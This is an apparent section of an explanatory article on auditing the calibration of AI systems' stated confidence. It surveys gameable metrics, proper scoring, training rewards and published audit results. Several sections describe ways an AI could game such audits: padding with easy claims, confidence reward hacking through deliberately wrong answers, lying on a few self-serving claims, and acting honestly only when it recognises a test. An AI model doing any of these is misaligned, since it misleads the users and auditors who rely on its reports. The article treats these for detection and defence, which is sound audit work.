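### Padding the audit with easy claims

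The simplest trick is to state the base rate every time, like the forecaster who always says 30%. Any auditor will notice identical confidences, but padding is harder to notice.

Suppose a system makes 100 hard claims at 90% confidence and only 60 are true, so it is overconfident by 30 points. It also makes 300 trivial claims, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and all of them are true. If it states the trivial claims at 90% confidence too, 360 of its 400 claims are true, or exactly 90%.

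| How the system states its 400 claims | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard claims at 90%, trivial ones at 100% | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| All claims at 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| Hard claims at 60%, trivial ones at 100% | 0 | 0.060 |

Lowering the stated confidence in the trivial claims from 100% to 90% removes all of the measured calibration error, although the hard claims are as overconfident as before. The same cancellation hid the errors on statistical claims, but here someone could arrange it on purpose. The Brier score gets worse, for reasons explained below.

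Training that rewards a low expected calibration error (ECE) could teach a system to pad long answers with simple facts and understate its confidence in them, even if no developer planned this. An auditor who separates hard claims from trivial ones will find the problem at once. Fixing the questions in advance also helps, because padding depends on the system choosing which claims to make, as it does in long answers.

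### Calibration without any knowledge

Stating the base rate requires some idea of how often the claims are true, but a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can pass a test of the overall calibration gap without knowing this. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a method. The forecaster keeps a running total of the forecasts minus the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. The first forecast is 50%. After that, the forecaster says 0% whenever the total is positive and 100% whenever it is negative.

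If it rains on the first day, the total is −0.5, so the next forecast is 100%. More rain leaves the total at −0.5, and a dry day moves it to +0.5. The total is never more than 0.5 from zero, so after 100 days the mean forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather has been.

A table by confidence level would usually expose these useless forecasts, because some of the days given a 100% chance of rain would be dry. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can become calibrated at every confidence level as well, on any sequence of outcomes.

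The forecaster has to randomise. Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can work out each forecast, then make it rain when the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 points. *U-Calibration* (2023) also uses this argument. If the forecaster randomises, Nature may know the method and all earlier forecasts, but must choose today's weather without seeing today's random draw.

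Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the results that followed, give a short proof:

1. Fix the number of days and allow only round forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Each side then has a finite number of strategies. The forecaster tries to minimise the average squared calibration gap, and Nature tries to maximise it.
2. Suppose Nature had to go first and announce its plan, including the probabilities of any random choices. Each day, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain from the plan and the weather so far, and round it to the nearest 10%.
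3. Rounding changes each probability by at most 5 points. On the days with a forecast of 70%, the chance of rain was therefore between 65% and 75%, and over many such days the frequency of rain will be close to that range. Levels that the forecaster seldom uses may be further off, but they carry little weight. With more days, the forecaster can round more finely and make the gap as small as desired.
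4. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, neither side does worse by having to announce its randomised strategy first. The forecaster can keep the gap small against any plan that Nature announces. So there must also be one randomised method that keeps the expected gap small against every plan, including every fixed sequence of weather.

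This proof shows only that such a method exists, but the 1998 paper and several later ones construct one. The guarantee takes effect slowly. In the original result, the total calibration error over *T* forecasts grows in proportion to *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, so the average error per forecast shrinks as *T*<sup>−1/3</sup>, and cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many forecasts. Mathematicians recently proved that the exponent can be below 2/3, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) investigates how far below. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that the guarantee disappears if someone who controls the event sees the forecast before acting, because that person can then do what Nature does to a fixed rule.

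Testing more groups of days doesn't restore the auditor's advantage. According to the 2011 survey, a forecaster can also become calibrated on even days, on days after rain, and on every other selection that a computer program could make from past outcomes. To do this, the forecaster has to learn patterns from the record. If it rains only on even days, the forecasts must eventually approach 100% for even days and 0% for odd days. Passing such a test therefore shows that the forecaster has learned patterns from past outcomes, but it doesn't show any knowledge of meteorology.

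Most AI systems can't use these methods on ordinary factual claims, because they don't get feedback on which claims were true before making the next ones. Padding and reporting the base rate are more realistic tricks for them. A system that issues daily forecasts and receives the results could use the full method.

### Tests that require knowledge

An ignorant forecaster can also pass many tests stricter than calibration. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows this for any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. An ignorant forecaster can also have at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, on every sequence of outcomes.

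The proof uses the same game. If Nature announces a random plan, that plan is a set of probabilities for the weather. The forecaster can repeat them and pass, because the test has to pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster also has a method that works without the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because choosing at random among tests of this kind produces another test of the same kind.

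*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of how a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a test. Before a ten-day period, the forecaster assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. The forecaster passes if the sequence that occurs had a higher probability under the forecast than under a benchmark chosen by the tester. An ignorant forecaster can copy the benchmark, pick one sequence at random, and redistribute all of its probability among the other 1,023. Each of those is then slightly more probable than under the benchmark, so the forecaster fails only if the picked sequence occurs, a chance of 1 in 1,024.

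Stronger tests drop one of Sandroni's assumptions, for example by asking for more than the forecasts themselves. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that accepts true probabilities and uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Shmaya extended this to practically any test of one forecaster's day-by-day predictions. But a test can require real knowledge if the forecaster must give a complete theory at the start, including what it would predict after events that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009). These tests can take an extremely long time to reject an ignorant forecaster, so they are mainly of theoretical interest. Still, auditors can get hypothetical forecasts from an AI system far more easily than from a person, by running copies of it on invented histories.

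Another way is to limit what Nature can do. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a test that works when the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Pomatto worked out in general which limits make a test possible. Whenever one is possible, the best test compares the forecaster with an imaginary rival who starts with little information and learns from the data. Forecasts that break the limits fail automatically, which can rule out the trick of deleting one sequence. But Olszewski and Sandroni noticed that a tester who knows the outcomes follow a simple enough process could learn the probabilities from the data and wouldn't need the forecaster.

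The third way is to compare several forecasters. The 2011 survey describes a test of whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. An ignorant forecaster who can't predict the others' forecasts can't be sure of passing it. The survey also describes a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is believed to be beyond ordinary computers.

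Comparison is the most practical approach for an audit of AI claims. A score such as the Brier score can show that a system's probabilities are more accurate than those of a constant forecast or a simple rival on the same claims. The score can't show by itself that the probabilities are the true ones, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the outcomes are.

### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

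The proof takes one line. Suppose a system judges that a claim has probability *p* of being true and states confidence *c*. With probability *p* the claim is true and scores (1 − *c*)², and otherwise it scores *c*², so the expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on what the system states, and the squared term is zero only when *c* = *p*, so any exaggeration or understatement makes the expected score worse. In the padding example, stating 90% instead of 60% adds 0.09 to the expected score for each hard claim, and stating 90% instead of 100% adds 0.01 for each trivial one. Averaged over the 400 claims, these additions produce the 0.03 difference between the second and third rows of the table.

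The proof covers only whether the system reports its own estimate honestly, and that estimate may be wrong. The incentive against small lies is also weak, since shading an estimate by 5 points worsens the expected score by only 0.0025. The proof also assumes that the system, or its developer, wants the best average score, which may not be true when the audit has a pass mark. Suppose an audit of a single claim requires a Brier score below 0.1, and the system thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true. Stating 60% scores either 0.16 or 0.36, so it always fails, while stating 100% has a 60% chance of passing by the system's own estimate. Luck matters less over hundreds of claims, so a large audit gives the system less incentive to exaggerate.

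### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

The Brier score can't replace the ECE, because it doesn't measure calibration alone. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that shrinks to zero for calibrated systems and is also truthful. A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them.

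In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found that none of the existing measures they examined has both properties. In their example, each group of three outcomes consists of a fair coin toss, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 groups, the coin will typically land on 1 a few times more or less than 50, so the honest forecaster's ECE is about 0.013.

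A dishonest forecaster can get a calibration error of exactly zero. If the toss comes up 1, this forecaster also says 50% for the second outcome, which is sure to be 0. If the toss comes up 0, the forecaster is honest about the second outcome but says 50% for the third, which is sure to be 1. Either way, there are two forecasts of 50%, one followed by a 1 and the other by a 0. Hiding a known outcome eliminates the calibration error but doubles the Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

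Haghtalab and colleagues propose measuring the calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts, where each forecast has a 50% chance of being included, and averaging over all such subsets. A forecaster then gains much less by skewing later forecasts to cancel earlier errors, because a subset may include an error without the forecast meant to cancel it. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any forecaster could achieve.

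Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no measure can be perfectly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time. Under any measure, some rare run of bad luck can make honest forecasts look miscalibrated, and the forecaster can then improve the score by misreporting. But they also built measures under which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. These measures subtract an allowance for chance error and add a small multiple of the Brier score. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) found a related fault in measures based on users' decisions, which can reward forecasters for hedging against future bad luck, whereas older measures reward them for patching up past errors.

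Most audits of AI systems are simpler, because the system makes all its claims before anyone scores them. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that a measure can be perfectly truthful in that case, though the usual measures still are not. The paper considers claims whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An honest system gives every claim a different number, so each claim forms a group of one and the unbinned ECE is at least 0.33. A system that assigns 50% to every claim would score about 0.013 on 1,000 claims. The paper also proves that replacing every stated confidence with the average never raises the ECE, the smooth calibration error or the distance to calibration, whatever the outcomes.

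Their own measure, averaged two-bin calibration error, separates claims with stated confidence below a cutoff from the rest. It sums stated confidence minus outcome within each bin, squares the two sums, adds the squares, and divides by the square of the number of claims. The final score is the average of this result over all cutoffs between 0 and 1.

This measure is truthful because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. For an honest system, the bins' squares therefore add up on average to the total of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the claims, however the claims are binned, so the system gains nothing by moving claims between bins. The squared version of the ordinary binned ECE divides each bin's square by the number of claims in the bin. Each extra bin then adds chance error, which a system can reduce by putting all its claims in one bin.

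Even a truthful calibration measure barely penalises padding. If the audit always contains exactly 100 hard claims and 300 trivial ones, a system that states all of them at 90% confidence has the same expected error as an honest one, because all calibrated predictions do equally well. If the auditor draws the claims at random, the mix varies and honesty has a small advantage, which disappears as the sample grows. A truthful measure stops rewarding systems for hiding what they know, but the auditor still needs the Brier score or another proper score to penalise them for it.

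### Training on the score

Language models often learn to answer questions through reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a numerical reward and adjusts the model towards answers that earn more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both this training and the benchmarks used to compare models encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0.

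They propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers. One version sets a threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model benefits from answering only if it is more than 75% sure. This removes the reward for wild guesses, but it shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold.

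In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence along with its answer. The model's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. By the proof above, the model does best to state its true chance *p* of being right. Its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct.

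They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They then tested the model on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
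| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Much of that gain was possible without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The model trained only on correctness had a Brier score of 0.37, equal to its error rate, which suggests that it gave near-certain confidence almost every time. If the model trained on both correctness and calibration had stated its overall success rate, 62%, for every answer, it would have scored about 0.236. Its actual score was 0.21, so matching confidence to the overall success rate could account for more than four fifths of the improvement. The rest reflected some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the model assigned higher confidence to the right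 answer 69% of the time, compared with 50%, no better than chance, after training on correctness alone.

On the other datasets, the calibration error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA, though still less than half that of the model trained only on correctness. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems instead, the expected calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for correctness-only training. Outside its training material, the model trained on HotpotQA also gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. An auditor who tests such a model on questions like those it trained on will therefore greatly overestimate its calibration in general use. The auditor should ask the developer which data and which score the training used, and test the model on claims from other sources.

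A badly designed reward can do more damage. If the reward consists only of the Brier penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% loses nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. It can happen even when correct answers earn a point. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so deliberate errors score better than honest answers only on hard questions. Using the logarithmic score as the penalty has a similar effect below about 65%.

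In experiments on practical datasets, Tan and colleagues found such selective hacking with rewards that allow it, while rewards designed to prevent it were resistant. A model that hacks its reward this way looks excellent in a calibration audit, since it gives 0% to answers that are certainly wrong. The damage shows up only in its accuracy, so the auditor should compare its accuracy before and after training. Tan and colleagues also showed that even rewards under which honest reporting is optimal can tilt a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on which of the two they penalise more.

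Researchers disagree about whether one reward can train a model to be both accurate and calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) confirms that training on correctness alone makes overconfidence worse, but reports that existing methods of training for both at once noticeably reduce accuracy. The loss in Damani and colleagues' main experiment was only 0.9 points. *RL-ARC* (2026) still combines a correctness reward with a Brier score, and also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

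### Misleading on only a few claims

A system could also be honest about nearly everything and mislead on a few claims that matter to it or its developer. The basic defence is to choose the claims to check at random, after the system has made them. The system then can't limit its honesty to the claims that will be checked. Scoring a random subset discourages repairs to the record for the same reason.

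Random sampling is a weak defence if the misleading claims are rare. Suppose a system states all its claims with 99% confidence, and 1% of them are deliberately false. A random sample of 300 claims has a 95% chance of including at least one of these. If only 0.1% are deliberately false, the chance falls to 26%, and at 0.01% it is 3%.

Even when the sample includes a misleading claim, the auditor may not recognise it. About three of 300 honest claims stated with 99% confidence would be false anyway, so a lie in the sample looks like one more mistake. When 1% of the claims are lies, the error rate is about 2% instead of 1%, and detecting the difference takes about 800 checks. When 0.1% are lies, it takes roughly 65,000. A system could also eliminate the calibration gap by adding a few easy claims. If it states all its claims with 90% confidence and 1% of them are lies, the gap is zero when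 90.9% of the others are true, and no number of random checks would reveal one.

The auditor can catch more lies by sampling claims where a system would have something to gain from lying. Suppose a log of 100,000 claims contains 20 lies, all of them among 400 claims about the developer's own products. A random sample of 300 from the whole log has only a 6% chance of including one. If the auditor checks 100 of the 400 product claims, the chance is above 99%, and the sample will contain about five lies, enough to stand out if the system states these claims with 99% confidence. The auditor can also read the false claims together. Honest mistakes about a product should sometimes make it look worse than it is, so errors that all favor the product suggest lying. These methods don't help if the lies follow a pattern that nobody has thought of.

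Random selection also works only if the system behaves the same way in an audit as in ordinary use. Researchers have found that language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A system that was honest whenever it recognised a test could pass an audit of any size, because the sample would contain none of its misleading claims. This is another reason to draw claims from logs of ordinary use, and the system should not be able to tell which conversations will be logged.

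Logs don't solve the problem of claims that nobody can check. A system that lied only about matters with little evidence would leave the auditor with claims labeled unresolved and few proven errors. The auditor should be suspicious if unresolved claims are unusually common on a subject where the system or its developer has an interest.

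## What audits of language models have found

Published calibration errors for language models range from under 5 percentage points on trivia to almost 90 on very hard expert questions, and much of that range comes from the difficulty of the questions.

### The early findings

Studies in 2022 and 2023, including one by Kadavath and colleagues, found that the token probabilities of large pretrained models were very well calibrated after a simple correction that made them all more extreme or all less extreme. Developers then began to train models on human preferences, which rewards the answers people like best. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, showed that this training generally made the probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well calibrated, and they cited OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as raising the same concern. They also found that asking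 a model to state a probability partly corrected the problem. On 1,000 trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 when they estimated its probabilities from ten repeated answers and 0.024 when it stated a probability. On 817 questions designed around common misconceptions, the ECE fell only from 0.445 to 0.350, though asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.198. But Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, had a higher ECE on science questions when it stated a probability.

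Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is no longer clearly better than using its token probabilities. In multilingual tests by Terranova and colleagues, token probabilities were the best calibrated measure on multiple-choice questions and stated numbers were the worst. Developers can now train a model directly to state calibrated numbers, as Damani and colleagues did, so a result from 2023 is weak evidence about a model trained in 2026.

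### Short questions with known answers

Current models have small calibration errors on trivia. In the audit by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had expected calibration errors of 2.9 and 4.8 points on about 100 questions after label corrections. Chance could produce errors of that size in so small a sample. Both models got more than 90% of the questions right, so either could have stated 90% confidence every time and been almost calibrated.

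ffrench-Constant and colleagues used harder questions in their 200-question test of 15 commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% right. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 76.0% right but had the same Brier score, 0.103, and a slightly lower ECE (6.9 points against 8.6). A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the volunteer's Brier score was 0.105 and Sonnet 4.5's was 0.183, so the volunteer had a much better idea of which answers were guesses.

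Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Random guessing scores this well partly because the guesses are so predictably wrong, so a fairer baseline is a constant forecast equal to the model's own accuracy. Of these five models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the constant forecast, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about the same, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse (0.367 against 0.247).

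The stronger models were underconfident on the facts they were unlikely to know. They usually stated 25% confidence but chose the right answer far more often than that, perhaps because the options contained clues.

The test's main weakness is its size. On 200 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of several points, so the results can't separate the best models from one another or from the volunteer. Refusals are another problem. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, and the researchers scored each of these cases as a random guess at 25%. Most refusals on the word-recall questions were about copyright, so they don't show that the model was unsure.

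A model that is well calibrated on general questions may not be well calibrated on medical ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of clinical questions by Testoni and Calixto as evidence that calibration varies significantly between domains.

### Very hard expert questions

The largest calibration errors for well-known models come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), in which eight models answered questions and stated their confidence from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o got 2.7% right and had a calibration error of 89 points, and all eight had errors of at least 73 points. This error is the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, and it is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups.

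Part of this error comes from how the organisers chose the questions. They tried each submission on several leading models and generally kept it only if the models failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% on 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. On an exam of only those 100 questions, its calibration error would be about 90 points. So the real exam can't measure how often a stated 90% is wrong in general. Later models played no part in the selection, but they probably share many of the earlier models' mistakes.

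Newer models have lower errors. The *Nature* version of the study, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), adds GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers later models, and an encyclopedia article of the same name reproduces some of the leaderboard's figures as of 1 May 2026.

A model's average gap can't exceed its root mean square gap. Adding the calibration error to the accuracy therefore gives a rough upper limit on the model's mean stated confidence:

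| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 points | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 points | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 points | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 points | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points | 97% |

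If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, its calibration error falls by one point for each point of accuracy it gains, until its accuracy reaches 90%. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 25 points and calibration error fell by 21, so the gain in accuracy can explain the whole improvement in calibration. GPT-5, by contrast, was less confident than GPT-4o as well as more accurate. Its mean confidence was at most about 75%, whereas GPT-4o's must have been around 80% or more to produce an error of 89.

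The leaderboard, which Scale Labs updated in September 2026, also shows how much calibration error can differ between models with similar accuracy. One entry has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points, less than half the error of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at the same accuracy. The most accurate entry, at 54.8%, has an error of 39 points. The entry for Sonnet 5.5, a newly added model, lists an accuracy of 46.1% but no figure for calibration error.

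Measured calibration errors on this exam will probably fall as accuracy rises, whether or not models get better at judging which of their answers are right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 80% accuracy on a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. A model that accurate could state 90% confidence in every answer and be overconfident by only 10 points. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the published calibration errors, as corrections by Zhai and colleagues showed for GPT-5.2.

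### Football matches and unsolved problems

Forecasts test a model's judgement more cleanly than trivia does, because the model can't have memorised the result of an unplayed match. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected football forecasts from seven model versions, each giving probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. The researchers averaged the probabilities across the seven versions and compared the averages with the results. The calibration curves broadly followed the diagonal, with deviations in several ranges but no consistent bias.

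This result is encouraging, but it describes the average of seven models. One model's overconfidence could cancel another's underconfidence, so any single model might be worse calibrated than the curves suggest. Football is also a favourable case, because past results give a good idea of how often home teams win and matches end in a draw.

The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. These ratings were informative, though they weren't calibrated probabilities. The outcome to which a model gave the highest probability occurred in 49.8% of the forecasts with the lowest relative confidence and 73.1% of those with the highest. The mean Brier score improved from 0.620 in the first group to 0.423 in the second. These scores use Brier's original scale, on which giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third would score 0.667.

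Models do much worse at forecasting their own success on unsolved problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test in which a leading model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The estimates implied about 54 successes, but the model resolved nine.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Share resolved |
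|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model was overconfident by 51 points on average. If the outcomes were independent and its probabilities correct, the chance of nine or fewer successes would be about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. Conjectures in one field are unlikely to be fully independent, but no plausible correlation would reconcile those probabilities with the results. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time and far worse than the 0.093 for stating 10%. Miscalibration accounts for about three quarters of the model's score under Murphy's decomposition.

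The estimates were still useful for choosing problems. The 26 conjectures rated at 70% or above included six of the nine successes, so someone who tried only those would have found two thirds of the solutions with 30% of the attempts. The test covers only one model and one field. Every stated chance was at least 50%, so the test can't show whether the model would have been right about problems it rated as hopeless.

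### Sixteen African languages

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested open models in English and 16 African languages. The main benchmark, AfriMMLU, has 500 multiple-choice questions in each language, professionally translated from English. Most of the analysis covers seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters each. Each model answered every question four times, with the options in a different order each time. Grimbly mainly measured a model's confidence as the token probability of the option it chose.

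The models were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English, and their ECE was 19 points higher, at 43. The difference varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 22 points in English and 24 in the African languages, while Qwen2.5 32B had an ECE of 15 in English and 48 in the African languages.

Grimbly mainly measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so uninformative confidence scores 50%. The average AUROC was 82% in English and 60% in the African languages.

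The gap could mean that the models' confidence is less informative in those languages. It could also mean that the questions are harder for the models there, since confidence may work poorly on hard questions in any language. To investigate, Grimbly gave each English question a difficulty score, which was the share of 5,226 other models that had got it wrong, and then changed which English questions the African results were compared with:

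| Comparison | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | −21.6 points | −23.3 to −19.8 |
| Only the hardest English questions, until accuracy matches | +1.5 points | −3.9 to +5.6 |
| The same hardest questions in both languages | −4.6 points | −10.1 to −0.1 |
| All English questions, with extra weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.1 points | −4.8 to +5.7 |
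| Questions of equal English difficulty | −19.1 points | −20.9 to −17.2 |

The gap almost disappears when the African results are compared with the hardest English questions, selected so that accuracy matches, because confidence is also a poor guide to correctness on those questions. The difference in ECE reverses, with the African results better calibrated by 9 points, since the models answer many hard English questions confidently and wrongly. Low accuracy alone doesn't cause the gap, which stayed at about 22 points when Grimbly randomly discarded correct English answers until the accuracies matched.

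To compare languages at equal difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English, compared the languages within each group and averaged the results. Most of the gap remained. Between 54% and 91% of it remained with a second difficulty score, based on the errors of the other models in the study, and other ways of weighting the groups.

The comparison can't establish that language causes most of the gap, because a question that is easy in English may be very hard for a model that reads Wolof badly. In the four easiest groups, accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages than in English. Across groups and models, the gap in AUROC closely followed the gap in accuracy. It was near zero where the accuracies were equal, but both accuracies were then close to the level expected from guessing. Grimbly therefore concludes that the data can't separate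 weaker confidence from harder questions, and recommends reporting the raw gap alongside one adjusted for difficulty.

Two further results suggest that part of the gap comes from difficulty reading the African languages. Machine-translating the questions back into English closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty. On elementary mathematics, where most of the answer options are numbers, the raw gap was about half as large. Larger models didn't close the overall gap. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

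Stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probabilities in the African languages, but not in English. On questions where both methods gave a usable answer, the expected calibration error in the African languages was 56 points for stated confidence and 43 for token probabilities, while in English it was 23 for both. Tian and colleagues had found stated confidence to be better calibrated mainly in large commercial models answering in English.

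These errors matter if a model is supposed to answer only when it is confident and pass other questions to a person. To keep its error rate no higher than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. With the same answers, it could have answered 51% if it had been more confident in every correct answer than in any wrong one. A standard recalibration cut the ECE from 43 points to about 5, but it didn't change the share of questions the model could answer at that error rate, because it left the answers in the same order of confidence.

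The study used translated multiple-choice questions, English prompts and fairly small models, which limits how far its findings apply. The commercial model Jev did far better in the threshold test, with an ECE of at most 3 points in each of 52 locales, but that task was much easier.

### Better calibrated or only more accurate

Calibration errors from different studies are rarely comparable. A model that always stated 90% would look almost perfectly calibrated on the trivia questions, where accuracy was about 91%, but overconfident by more than 85 points on an exam where it got 4% right. Studies also use different measures. If half of a model's answers have no gap between confidence and accuracy and the other half have a gap of 20 points, the ECE is 10 points but the root mean square error is about 14. Kim and Kang showed that changing the prompt can also be enough to reverse a ranking.

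Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave successive models the same questions and the same prompt:

| Older and newer model | Accuracy | ECE in points | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5 | 67.3% → 74.5% | 12.4 → 14.1 | 0.191 → 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 74.5% → 76.0% | 14.1 → 6.9 | 0.149 → 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 11.0 → 9.6 | 0.183 → 0.145 |
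| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% → 82.7% | 19.8 → 8.6 | 0.213 → 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.6% → 55.3% | 18.8 → 34.4 | 0.227 → 0.367 |

The change from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is the best evidence of a real improvement, because the ECE halved while accuracy hardly changed. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 but had a clearly better Brier score, so its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The Gemini Pro models improved in both accuracy and Brier score. Their Brier score fell by 0.110, but the higher accuracy alone would account for about 0.07 of that, since even a constant forecast scores better when more answers are right.

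Newer models were not always better calibrated. Opus 4.5 was more accurate than Opus 4.1 but no better calibrated, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse than the older Flash model on every measure, though it may be a smaller and cheaper model. More reasoning seems to help up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting, while its accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%.

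Some recent models are therefore better calibrated than their predecessors, but calibration has improved less steadily than accuracy, and part of the published improvement comes from accuracy alone. These overall figures could also hide regions of large error like those that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found. The direct comparison only covers models up to early 2026, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra continues the improvement. This would be much easier to check if leaderboards published each model's mean stated confidence next to its accuracy.
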